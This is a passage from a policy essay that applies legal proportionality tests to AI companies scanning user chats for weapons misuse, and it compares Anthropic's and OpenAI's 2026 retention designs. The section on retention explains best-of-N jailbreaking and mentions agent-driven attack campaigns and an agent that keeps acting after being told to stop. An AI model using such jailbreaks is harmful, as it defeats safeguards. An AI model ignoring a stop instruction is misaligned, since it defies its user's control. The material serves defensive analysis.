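Test results may also fail to carry over to real use. Kuhlmann reports that facial recognition systems reach up to 99.97% accuracy in standard tests when they check one face against one clear reference image. The best system managed 94.4% at identifying passengers walking through a boarding gate, and leading systems at a sports venue managed between 36% and 87%, depending on where the cameras were. Mukundan and colleagues explain one reason for such gaps. If engineers split a single dataset at random into training and test samples, any quirk of the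 dataset ends up in both, and a model can score well by exploiting it. For instance, the dangerous examples used to build a chat scanner might all come from the same four biologists, who write in full sentences, so the scanner could score well by flagging full sentences.

To audit flags, reviewers take a random sample of flagged chats from real traffic and record how many were genuine attempts. This measures how often the flags are wrong, but not how much the detector missed. To find missed cases, staff would have to read unflagged chats, and if one chat in a million is dangerous, they would read an enormous number of private conversations to find very few dangerous ones. So the company also needs to test the detector on known cases to estimate how many it misses. A fall in the number of flags over time is weak evidence of success, since users may have learned to word their requests differently.

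The auditors also need to decide what a flag should mean. A detector may recognise dangerous biology very well and still reveal little about whether the person asking intends harm. Mukundan and colleagues make the same point about hiring software that predicts how long applicants will stay in a job. An employer who reads a low score as laziness is claiming something the software didn't measure. Vera Wilde's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Internet Policy Review, 2026) describes a case in which prosecutors in one German state declined to open about 2,300 investigations because criminals had hijacked the accounts that automated systems flagged for child abuse material.

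Finally, the company should count only what the measure adds to its existing safeguards. The model may already refuse most requests for help with weapons, and other users may report some of the rest. If human readers find nine dangerous chats but the model had already refused to help in seven of them, the reading may have prevented harm in two. Knowing about the other seven users might still be useful, but for a different aim, such as identifying dangerous people.

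### Why most flags are false

The base rate is how common the thing searched for is among everything examined. When it is very low, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms. Take 10 million chats, of which 10 are dangerous, and a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

- The detector finds 9 of the 10 dangerous chats (10 × 0.9).
- It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones (9,999,990 × 0.001).

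Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. The share of flags that are correct is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. Here *b* is one in a million, so the false-alarm term, *f*(1 − *b*), is much larger than *sb*.

Now the company adds a second check, which keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones:

| | Dangerous chats | Harmless chats | Share that is dangerous |
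|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Left after the second check | about 8 | about 100 | about 1 in 13 |

The company has narrowed a huge number of chats, ten of them dangerous, to a list of 108 that a small team could read carefully in a few days. It has missed about two of the ten dangerous chats.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, so the second check is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless chat that the detector flagged than any other harmless chat. In practice, it often will be more likely to do so. The harmless chats that a detector flags tend to come from virologists, thriller writers and students of the history of warfare, and they may look alarming to anyone. If the second check keeps 20% of these chats instead of 1%, the final list has 8 dangerous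 chats among about 2,000, or roughly one in 250. The company should therefore test the second check on chats that the detector has already flagged rather than on ordinary ones.

Having people do the second check does not make its errors independent of the first check's. Thönnes and Vavoula note that reviewers tend to trust automated results too much, especially results that match their own prejudices. They also doubt that officials facing thousands of false matches can engage with each one meaningfully. Yet reviewers need to know something about why the software flagged a case. EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights* reports that the Advocate General advising the Court of Justice in the airline case thought human review could not work otherwise. One compromise is for reviewers to record a judgement before seeing the detector's reasons,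 then reconsider once they have seen them.

In the example, the measure passes the suitability test when both checks work, because finding about 8 of 10 dangerous chats is a real contribution. The false flags do not change that, because they burden other people without reducing the number of dangerous chats found. Without the second check, the detector might not pass. If the 10 million chats are a day's traffic and each flag takes ten minutes to read, the company would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. With only five, it would read about 240 flags a day and would probably miss all nine dangerous chats that the detector flagged. The Court of Justice was right to make the suitability of automated screening depend on what happens afterwards.

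The example also leaves much for the later stages to decide. Staff or software must examine about 10,000 harmless chats to produce the shorter list. If staff read whole conversations under users' names, the company commits 10,000 serious interferences to find 8 dangerous chats, and the reviewer at stage three will want to know whether software could do it instead. The list of 108 is a reasonable basis for a closer look but would be a poor one for referrals, because the police would visit about 12 harmless people for every dangerous one.

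The calculation depends on a base rate that nobody really knows. If only one of the 10 million chats is dangerous, the final list contains about 100 harmless chats and, on average, fewer than one dangerous chat. If none is dangerous, everyone on the list is innocent. A company should run the calculation with several base rates, including a very low one, and show the reviewer all the results.

### Users who move elsewhere

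Monitoring also changes who uses the service. A determined attacker who knows that a company scans its chats can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, and run it privately on suitable hardware. This effect is called displacement, and the people the company most wants to find are probably the most likely to leave.

Courts do not find a measure unsuitable just because some people can evade it. Opponents of the German storage law pointed out that criminals could avoid it by using internet cafés, foreign phone services or prepaid phones registered under false names. The Federal Constitutional Court held that this did not make the storage unsuitable, since it would still help in many cases. In the Canadian tobacco case, the ban did not cover imported publications, and the government itself estimated that 65% of the magazine market would still carry tobacco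 advertisements. McLachlin thought this made the aim less significant, but accepted that even a small reduction in smoking could be a significant benefit.

The same reasoning applies to chat scanning. Some would-be attackers are careless, some do not know about the scanning, and some cannot run a large model themselves. Scanning also has some value if it drives attackers to a less capable model. How much depends on the gap between the monitored model and the best model people can download, so a company should repeat this part of the assessment whenever a strong open-weight model comes out.

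However, displacement reduces the benefit and leaves the burden almost unchanged. Suppose five of the ten dangerous users in the example leave. The final list then contains about 4 dangerous chats instead of 8, but still about 100 harmless ones, because virologists and novelists have no reason to leave.

Whether a departure counts as a failure depends on the aim the company stated at stage one. If the aim is to detect people who seek help with a biological weapon, every dangerous user who leaves is a failure, because the company will never detect them. If the aim is to keep such people from getting help from the company's model, the same departure is a success. Both aims are defensible, but the company has to choose one before it sees the results. Otherwise it can count arrests as proof that the scanning detects dangerous users and an absence of arrests as proof that it deters them.

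Lawmakers sometimes create a way around a measure themselves. In July 2026 the EU again allowed platforms to scan users' chats for child sexual abuse material but exempted encrypted messaging services, as CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reports. The arrangement runs until 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). There may be good reasons to protect encryption, but a careful offender knows which services to use, and any estimate of what the scanning achieves has to allow for that.

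Displacement makes a measure unsuitable only when nearly everyone whom the aim concerns can easily switch to an unmonitored service. Suppose a company scans its chat app but not its developer interface, which runs the same model and takes anyone with a payment card two minutes to open. Once this is widely known, the scan will catch hardly anyone except the careless, and perhaps not many of them. The company can fix this by scanning both services, although the wider scan would need its own assessment. It cannot scan models that people run on their own machines, so it can only account for switching to those by lowering its estimate of how much the scanning achieves.

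## Stage three: whether something less intrusive would work as well

In the biological weapons example, staff who read every flagged conversation in full would open about 10,000 harmless ones to find 8 dangerous ones. Finding those 8 is enough to pass stage two. At stage three, the company has to show that it could not find them less intrusively, which requires comparing its measure with others.

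### Comparing the alternatives

The comparison has four steps:

1. List the real alternatives, including doing nothing new.
2. Estimate how well each would serve the aim and how much it would intrude.
3. Discard any alternative that another one beats on both counts, or beats on one and equals on the other.
4. Justify the choice among those that remain.

The list of alternatives deserves the most care, because a company that considers only its own proposal will always find it necessary. A reviewer can generate alternatives by changing one part of the measure at a time, for example by shortening the storage period or replacing a human reader with software. Other alternatives involve no monitoring, such as training the model to refuse more requests or offering detailed help with biology only to laboratories whose identity the company has checked. An alternative counts if the company could have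 it working soon enough to matter. Keeping only the existing safeguards also belongs on the list, because they already provide some protection.

The table compares five candidate measures for the same 10 million chats, 10 of them dangerous. The numbers are invented and are based on the assumptions that staff who have to review 10,000 chats miss as many dangerous ones as software would, and that one dangerous user seems harmless to a reader who sees only an extract.

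| Candidate | Dangerous chats found | Conversations staff open | Grade of human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new: the model refuses what it recognises | 0 | 0 | None |
| Staff read 10,000 random conversations in full | Almost always 0 | 10,000 | Serious |
| Staff read every flagged conversation in full, with names | 8 | About 10,000 | Serious |
| Software makes a second check; staff read what is left in full, with names | 8 | About 108 | Serious |
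| Software makes a second check; staff see extracts without names | 7 | Extracts from about 108 | Moderate |

Random reading fails this stage because it intrudes as much as reading every flagged conversation and finds almost nothing. Reading every flagged conversation also fails, because a second software check finds the same 8 chats and spares about 9,900 people the intrusion. Three candidates remain, and none of them is both less intrusive and more effective than another. Doing nothing new nearly always passes this stage, because no measure intrudes less, so passing is not a reason to choose it.

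A real company would have ranges instead of single numbers, so it should check whether any candidate it discarded would be kept if the estimates were somewhat different.

### How equal "equally effective" has to be

Whether full reading passes stage three now depends on the one dangerous chat that reading only extracts would miss, and German and Canadian judges would treat that chat differently.

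Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reads "equally effective" strictly. A measure fails this stage only if a milder alternative would clearly serve the aim just as well in every respect. In its 2010 ruling on telecoms records, the court rejected the alternative of preserving records only once a suspicion arises, because companies might already have deleted the older ones. Under this strict test, full reading passes, since 7 is less than 8.

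The Canadian reading is looser. The Supreme Court of Canada said in *Oakes* that a law should impair a right "as little as possible", but it later accepted laws that fall within a range of reasonable alternatives. It has also lowered the standard an alternative must meet. In a 2009 case, members of a Hutterite colony asked for driving licences without photographs because they objected to being photographed on religious grounds. The majority considered whether a less drastic measure would achieve the province's aim "in a real and substantial manner", even if not to the same extent. It decided that licences without photographs would significantly weaken the fight against identity theft, so the photograph requirement passed this stage and the court went on to the final balancing. Applied to the chats, this test might well rule out full reading, because reading extracts identifies seven-eighths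 as many dangerous users.

Each reading has a drawback. To decide whether seven-eighths is "substantial", a reviewer has to weigh how bad one missed attack would be against how much privacy is worth giving up to prevent it, which is already a form of balancing. The strict reading leaves this judgement to stage four, but it makes stage three easy to pass, because a milder measure is almost always a little less effective somewhere. Grimm, a former judge of the German court, observed that balancing matters much more in Germany than in Canada, where it has a residual role. Courts also tend to return to the alternatives while they balance.

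The strict reading of this stage suits a company better because it keeps the contestable judgement in the open, but it needs two additions. First, the company should have to prove that its measure is more effective than the milder one, and a difference too small for its tests to detect should count as no difference. Second, it should take the remaining milder measures forward to stage four, where the reviewer can compare full reading with extracts. Full reading finds one more dangerous chat but makes 108 intrusions serious instead of moderate. If full reading were the only measure considered at stage four, the company could credit it with all 8 chats.

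In the Canadian tobacco case, the government had the burden of proving that a partial advertising ban would work less well than a total one, and Justice McLachlin held that it had not done so. The government had commissioned studies of the alternatives but refused to disclose them, and she inferred that the results did not help its case. An AI company that has tested a less intrusive tool should likewise have to show the reviewer the results.

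### Three cybersecurity tests compared

Regulators can use the same method to compare the tests they require of AI companies. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies EU proportionality to model evaluations, not surveillance. These evaluations measure what an AI model can do and how dangerous that is. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and EU law requires the regulator to keep its demands proportionate. The article followed workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office, where several of its authors work, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

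Under this framework, an evaluation's suitability depends on its informational value, meaning how much it reveals about the risk it is supposed to assess. That value depends on how closely the evaluation resembles real conditions, whether it can detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, how directly it bears on the particular risk, and how rigorous the measurement is. An evaluation that every model passes, or every model fails, has little informational value. The framework sets no numerical minimum, so suitability would be decided case by case, with advice from scientists.

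One way to test necessity is to plot each evaluation's burden against its effectiveness. Burden includes the disruption to the provider's business and the money, staff time and computing power the evaluation takes. An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. These evaluations form a Pareto frontier, along which the regulator can learn more only by imposing a greater burden. Balancing then means choosing a point on this frontier.

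Their example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three methods, each of which has the model work through tasks in a controlled environment:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model the pieces of code that contain deliberately inserted flaws. It is cheap and easy to set up. A model that fails with this much help is probably not dangerous in this respect, but success reveals little, because real attackers get no such hints.
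- BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work and has a wider range of tasks, so fewer models score near zero or near the maximum. The evaluator has to set up and coordinate several systems, and running it costs more.
- CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and tests the whole process realistically from discovery to exploitation. It gives the firmest statistics and appears to be the most expensive.

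All three methods pass the necessity stage, because each can reach a level of effectiveness that neither of the others could reach with less burden. The choice between them is therefore left to the balancing stage. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and move to the heavier methods if there are signs of higher risk. They acknowledge that the final choice takes a normative judgement. They give no measured scores or costs, so their frontier is plausible but unconfirmed, and one or more of the methods may not belong on it.

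The example shows that the necessity stage may rule out few evaluations when effectiveness has several dimensions, because almost any evaluation is better than its rivals at something. The paper proposes agreeing on a set of measures of effectiveness, allowing for uncertainty, and then judging whether the remaining differences matter for the risk in question. If they are negligible, the evaluations count as equally effective and the regulator may require only the least burdensome.

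A company that uses the graph to assess its monitoring of users has to change what counts as burden. In Mougan and colleagues' article, a regulator restricts a company, so the company's expenses are part of the burden. When a company monitors its users, the users bear the restriction, so the burden axis should show the intrusion on them.

### Why Anthropic began to keep business customers' data

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide whether they could detect misuse of their strongest models without keeping what customers wrote. Many business customers had zero data retention. Under Anthropic's ordinary version, the company stores inputs and outputs only to comply with the law or combat misuse, but it keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

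On June 9 Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company now keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. The rule applied to Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5, and later to their successors. *Covered Models* adds that customers eligible for zero data retention could keep it if they stayed with earlier models.

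The reason was misuse spread over many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A program that checks all 300 together can immediately recognise an attack, while one that checks each request separately finds only an odd prompt, which the model probably refuses.

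Longer campaigns are harder to spot because each request may be harmless on its own. A user might ask for a script that lists the computers on a network, then for help with an error message, then for a polite email to someone in accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The problem can also arise without a malicious user. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop.

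So doing nothing new was not equally effective in June. A less intrusive option would have been to keep only a risk score for each request and look for patterns in the scores. That might catch best-of-N jailbreaking, where many versions of a prompt look suspicious, but it would probably miss a campaign in which every request scores as harmless. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), observes that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something over time. The remaining questions are what the system remembers, where it stores that information, and who can read it.

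### Three designs

Under the June policy, Anthropic keeps the text itself, unless the customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, in which case the cloud provider keeps it. Automated systems analyse requests together. By default no Anthropic employee can read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain circumstances, such as after an automated flag. A log the reviewers cannot alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Eligible organisations can add encryption keys they manage themselves.

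OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. For customers with zero data retention, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they find one, OpenAI receives a signal with the type and severity of the activity, but its staff cannot see the text. The customer can investigate using its own records and may share them with OpenAI to appeal. The exception is suspected child sexual abuse images, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because American law requires it to report them.

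*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective, describes the mechanism in more detail. When a classifier or sampling rule selects an exchange for storage, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's cloud storage, where the customer must leave them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index but no copy. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI cannot decrypt the record with its key alone.

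Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including banks, hospitals and law firms that found the June policy hard to accept. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer. Customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer must switch on all three to get the full privacy benefit.

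| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account, if chosen |
| Text stored | All prompts and outputs | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | A rolling window of activity |
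| Customer-held keys | Optional for eligible organisations | Available | Optional |
| Automated review | Across requests | Across requests | Across requests |
| Human review | Approved Anthropic staff, for example after a flag | Customer's staff; OpenAI staff only for suspected child abuse images | Customer's staff, if the customer chooses fully automated review by Anthropic |

Both newer designs were in use by December 2026, though neither was available to everyone. Convective dates the start of OpenAI's phased rollout to September 22. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform and the Amazon and Google clouds, with support for Microsoft's Foundry still to come. Each flag produces what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains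 neither prompts nor responses. OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper for September, which evidently exists, since its developer documentation now refers readers to an appendix of the paper.

The same documentation also allows OpenAI to use more intrusive options. After written notice, it may withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model, in one of two ways. The first is to store the text itself, encrypted, and exclude it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. The second is to keep flagged content and have people read it, which OpenAI may do only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The documentation sets no such condition for the first. Customers also need OpenAI's approval to get zero data retention at all. Without that approval, OpenAI may keep their prompts and responses in monitoring logs, normally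 for up to 30 days.

### Whether the newer designs work equally well

Detection could be just as good whichever cloud account holds the text, provided the same software reads the same text over the same period. But the two systems may not process the same text. Suppose an attacker spreads a campaign over 20 requests, none of which looks suspicious enough for a classifier to refer. Anthropic's June policy keeps all 20. If OpenAI's sampling rule selects 5% of exchanges (an invented figure), the chance that at least two of the 20 are stored is only about 26%, and software that relied on the stored records alone would need at least two to detect any pattern.

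Another possible weakness is in detecting attacks that span several companies. Someone with stolen credentials from five firms could send a few requests through each. A provider that holds all the data in one place can compare the five accounts. If each firm holds its own data, the provider needs a way to compare the accounts without pooling the text. Anthropic stresses the need to correlate activity across accounts, but it does not explain in its announcement whether Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can do this across different customers.

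The customer's own staff may be better at reviewing a flag than the provider's. A bank's security team would know if it had hired someone to attack its network and could clear the false alarm in a minute, while Anthropic's reviewers would have to guess. However, Anthropic's reviewers see attacks on many customers and may recognise a method that the bank has never met. Customer review also depends on someone reading the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must now staff the alert queue themselves, and a small firm may leave it unread for weeks.

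The arrangement works worst when the customer is the attacker. If the flag goes only to a criminal company, it warns the company that somebody has noticed. OpenAI's design should handle this better, because OpenAI also receives a signal and can use it to decide on enforcement. Anthropic's announcement mentions flags to the customer but no equivalent signal to Anthropic. Its real-time classifiers still check individual requests, but misuse spread across many requests evades those checks. Restricting the scheme to eligible organisations reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

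The public descriptions of the three designs don't report how many attacks each design detects, how many harmless projects it flags, or how long it takes before somebody stops the attacker. A company could compare the designs directly on these measures by having testers run a hundred multi-request attacks through test accounts under each one, with some attacks within one account and some across several customers. Gogia considers the architecture feasible and thinks the difficulty lies in verification, since customers need to know that the automated system sends out only what the provider describes. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads this kind of work there, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

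A reviewer also has to compare how intrusive the designs are, and the answer depends on who is affected. For a bank worried about its clients' secrets, keeping the text in its own account is clearly less intrusive. A clerk at the bank who asked the model about her depression may feel differently, because the person who might open her conversation was a stranger at Anthropic under the June policy and may now be a colleague in the security team. A Safety Case does not include her words, but her employer can look up the stored conversation. The reviewer should therefore grade the design separately for the customer and for the people who use the model at work, and ask the customer to limit who may open a conversation.

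Even with these gaps, the burden of proof leads to fairly clear conclusions. In June, 30-day retention was probably necessary for customers whom Anthropic had no other way to monitor across requests. The customer-held version did not exist yet, and customers who objected could use older models. By December, the same rule was much harder to defend for organisations that could use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic says the new design combines the privacy of zero data retention with the safety of monitoring across time and accounts. If it does, Anthropic no longer needs to store those customers' data; otherwise, Anthropic should be able to say which attacks the new design misses.

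The transitional arrangement raises a further doubt about the original rule. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready for them, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. The company evidently thinks it can accept single-request checks for these customers for some months. That may be sensible, since a large bank that supervises its own staff is a smaller risk than an unknown reseller. If so, a rule for all business customers was broader than necessary, and a reviewer in June should have asked for separate assessments of different groups.

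A finding that a measure is necessary depends on which alternatives were compared at the time. New designs can appear within three months, so a company should give the finding an expiry date and repeat the comparison by then, or sooner if a competitor launches a less intrusive design.

### Why consumers did not get the same option

None of this changed much for people with consumer accounts. Anthropic already kept their conversations, even if they paid, so the June policy did not affect them. OpenAI's new system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans either, and as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes, zero data retention never applied to those plans.

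There are some good reasons for the difference. Both designs depend on a customer that has its own cloud storage and a security team to investigate alerts. A person who uses a chatbot at home has neither, and an alert about her would go to the suspect herself. The provider also usually knows less about her than about a bank that has signed a contract. If the provider cannot hand the investigation to anyone else, its own staff may have to do some of the review.

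Bargaining power probably matters as well. Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every systemically important American bank, all of which could refuse to buy the product. Nobody represented consumers, although they are more likely than a bank to tell a chatbot about an illness or a divorce. Companies have a duty to justify a measure to the people it affects, even if those people cannot negotiate.

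The technical obstacles can be partly overcome. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services on infrastructure designed to keep the operator from seeing users' data. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* says its version uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer where outsiders cannot change the running code. Others can verify which code is running there through a procedure called attestation. Users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and whatever monitors for abuse, and these services do not show that a company could detect a month-long attack on such infrastructure.

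A company could use a less intrusive system that keeps consumers' chats encrypted, lets only verified software analyse them, and releases an extract to a human reviewer when the software finds a pattern of serious misuse. Users would not need their own security team. The system might miss attacks that the present one catches, or cost too much to run for hundreds of millions of people. A company that wants to keep storing consumers' chats in a form its staff can open should have to test this alternative and show where it falls short.

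## Stage four: weighing intrusion against benefit

A measure can pass the first three stages and still be a bad idea. Suppose a company could prevent one stolen password a year, but only if its staff read every user's conversations in full. The aim is legitimate, the reading serves it, and nothing milder would work as well, yet hardly anyone would think that preventing one theft justified the intrusion. At stage four the reviewer can reject such a measure, and also chooses between the candidates left from stage three, such as reading flagged chats in full or reading only extracts.

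The best-known account of how to do this weighing is Robert Alexy's, which consists of two rules and a formula.

### Two laws of balancing

Alexy (2003) describes two laws of balancing in *On Balancing and Subsumption*. Under the substantive law, the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. Under the epistemic law, the more serious the interference, the more certain the premises that justify it must be. A company therefore needs a more important aim and better evidence to have staff read chats with users' names attached than to have software score chats and keep no records.

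The substantive law is useful only if people can grade harm and importance without merely stating their preferences. Alexy thinks they can, at least in some cases, and offers two German decisions as examples.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Warnhinweise für Tabakerzeugnisse* (1997) concerned a rule that made tobacco companies print health warnings on their packets. The court considered this a light interference with their freedom to pursue an occupation. Alexy adds that a total ban on tobacco products would have been a serious interference, and that moderate measures lie between the two. Since smoking is very dangerous, the reasons for the warnings were serious. The court called the result of weighing a light interference against serious reasons "obvious".

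In the other case, the satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A Düsseldorf court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression, because it might make the magazine less willing to publish such satire. The judges then graded the harm each phrase did to the officer. "Born Murderer" was part of a running joke in which the magazine gave people invented surnames at birth, so the harm was moderate at most and could not justify a serious interference. "Cripple" did serious harm because it publicly humiliated a disabled man, and the court let this part of the award stand.

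The tobacco grades are hard to dispute, but the *Titanic* ones are easier to dispute. Many people would find it seriously harmful to call a soldier a born murderer, and Alexy accepts that the judges' grade is open to argument. Still, they gave reasons that others can examine and reject.

### What would be lost without the measure

Alexy judges the importance of an aim by what would happen if the decider dropped the measure. In the *Titanic* case, he asks how much the officer's rights would suffer if the magazine could call him a "cripple" without paying damages. The reviewer therefore compares two harms, the harm that the measure does and the harm that would follow without it. Nearly everyone agrees that preventing a biological attack is extremely important, so a reviewer who grades that aim in general, rather than the harm that would follow without the particular measure, can easily exaggerate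 its importance.

How important it is for a company to read flagged chats depends on how much worse off people would be if it stopped. If the model already refuses most dangerous requests, the reading might be only moderately important, even though an attack would be a disaster.

### The weight formula

Alexy combines the two laws in one formula:

W(i,j) = (I_i × W_i × R_i) / (I_j × W_j × R_j)

The letter *i* stands for the right the measure restricts, here users' privacy, and *j* for the competing aim, here protection from attack.

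- W(i,j) is the concrete weight of the right, meaning its weight relative to the aim in this particular case.
- I_i is the intensity of the interference with the right.
- I_j is the importance of the aim, measured by the loss if the company dropped the measure.
- W_i and W_j are the abstract weights of the right and the aim, meaning how much each matters in general, whatever the facts of the case. Alexy's example is that the right to life has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes.
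- R_i and R_j are the reliability of the assumptions about how much the measure harms the right and how much it helps the aim.

Intensity, importance and abstract weight each take the value 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). Reliability is 1 if the assumptions are certain or reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible, and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure fails. If it is below 1, the measure stands. If it is exactly 1, there is a stalemate, and the decider is free to adopt the measure or not.

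The values double at each step because Alexy thinks interference with a right becomes increasingly hard to justify as it gets more severe. He also describes a finer scale with nine grades, running from 1 to 256. On that scale, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street gives the prisoner's freedom a concrete weight of 256 (256/1).

The arithmetic only combines the grades, so the reviewer has to justify each one. To the complaint that legal reasoning cannot be reduced to calculation, Alexy replies in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* that each number stands for a claim, such as "this interference is serious", which somebody has to defend with ordinary argument. Critics doubt that things as different as intrusion and benefit can be measured on the same scale. Even if they are right, the formula gives the reviewer a useful list of six judgements to write down.

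The formula's treatment of ties favours the company more than it should. Ties are common because the scale has only three steps, and equal grades produce a tie whenever everything else is equal. Borowski, in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, gives the example of a legal limit on nitrogen oxide from coal power plants. If the burden on the operators and the remaining harm to the environment are both moderate, parliament may choose the limit and a court may not overrule it. Borowski attributes this discretion to parliament's democratic legitimacy, which a company lacks. He also notes that the test's structure does not settle who should get the benefit of the doubt. Since the company carries the burden of justification, a reviewer has good reason to treat a tie as failing the test, at least when the interference is moderate or serious.

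The other feature is R_i, the reliability of the company's assumptions about the intrusion. If a company has never investigated how its monitoring affects users, those assumptions are unreliable, which lowers R_i and makes the monitoring easier to justify. Companies would then benefit from not investigating. A sensible correction is to set R_i at 1 unless the company has made a real effort to find out.

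### Cannabis and uncertain evidence

Alexy uses a German drugs case to show how reliability affects the result. The Federal Constitutional Court (1994) upheld criminal penalties for illegal dealings with cannabis, including acts that merely prepared for personal use of small amounts, even though the evidence of harm was uncertain. When the government proposed the law in 1971, it admitted that it could not adequately calculate the damage from legal cannabis but expected it to be very high. The court held that legislators have some discretion in predicting dangers and accepted their assumptions as "maintainable", which corresponds to plausible on Alexy's scale.

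Alexy works out from this how the court must have graded the interference. The importance of public health is at most 4, which falls to 2 (4 × 1/2) because the evidence is only plausible. The interference with liberty was certain, so R_i is 1, and he assumes equal abstract weights. Because the court upheld the law, the result cannot be above 1, so the interference cannot have been more than 2 (moderate).

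The deduction is valid, but it is a poor defence of the decision because Alexy infers the grade from the verdict. The court described criminal punishment as the state's most severe sanction, and the statute allowed up to five years in prison. If the interference was serious, the result is 2 and the law fails. The judges partly avoided this problem by relying on prosecutors and criminal courts, who were allowed to let minor offenders off. "Moderate" may be a fair grade for the law as officials were supposed to apply it, but hardly for the law as written. A safety team can make the same mistake if it decides to read the chats and then looks for grades that permit it, so it should write down the grades before anyone calculates the result.

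Evidence can also stay uncertain for a long time. In 1971 the government expected concrete research results within about five years. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to reopen the question because the lower courts referring it had not shown any legally significant change in the facts or the law. A company that relies on plausible evidence should set a date by which it must have stronger evidence, rather than wait for its users to prove that something has changed.

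### Reading flagged chats from biology laboratories

A hypothetical company offers biology laboratories a model that answers detailed questions about pathogens. Software flags chats that seem to concern a weapon. An employee reads an extract from each flagged chat, with the account name hidden, and can pause the laboratory's access until somebody explains the work. The company deletes the extracts after 30 days. The laboratories know that employees read extracts, and they can complain.

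The intrusion is moderate (2), and it is certain (1) because the company knows that its staff read the extracts. Assume for now that dropping the reading would cause a serious loss (4), and give privacy and protection from attack the same abstract weight (1 each). The result then depends on the evidence that the reading works:

- Reliable evidence might come from a trial in which readers found real attempts that every other safeguard had missed. The result is (2 × 1 × 1) / (4 × 1 × 1) = 0.5, and the measure stands.
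- Plausible evidence might come from a test in which readers recognised most of the disguised requests that biologists had written for them. The result is (2 × 1 × 1) / (4 × 1 × 1/2) = 1, a stalemate.
- Barely tenable evidence might be a manager's untested belief that an experienced reader would notice something odd. The result is (2 × 1 × 1) / (4 × 1 × 1/4) = 2, and the measure fails.

These results are reasonable. If staff instead read whole conversations with users' names attached, the intrusion is serious and each result doubles, so even reliable evidence leads only to a stalemate between intrusion and benefit.

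### When the aim is to prevent a catastrophe

Suppose the company argues that an engineered epidemic could kill millions of people, so protection from it deserves the highest abstract weight, 4, while privacy stays at 1. On the weakest evidence, the result for reading extracts falls from 2 to (2 × 1 × 1) / (4 × 4 × 1/4) = 0.5, so the manager's untested belief is now enough to justify reading them.

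| Evidence that the reading works | Extracts, equal abstract weights | Extracts, aim weighted 4 | Full reading with names, equal abstract weights | Full reading with names, aim weighted 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.25 |
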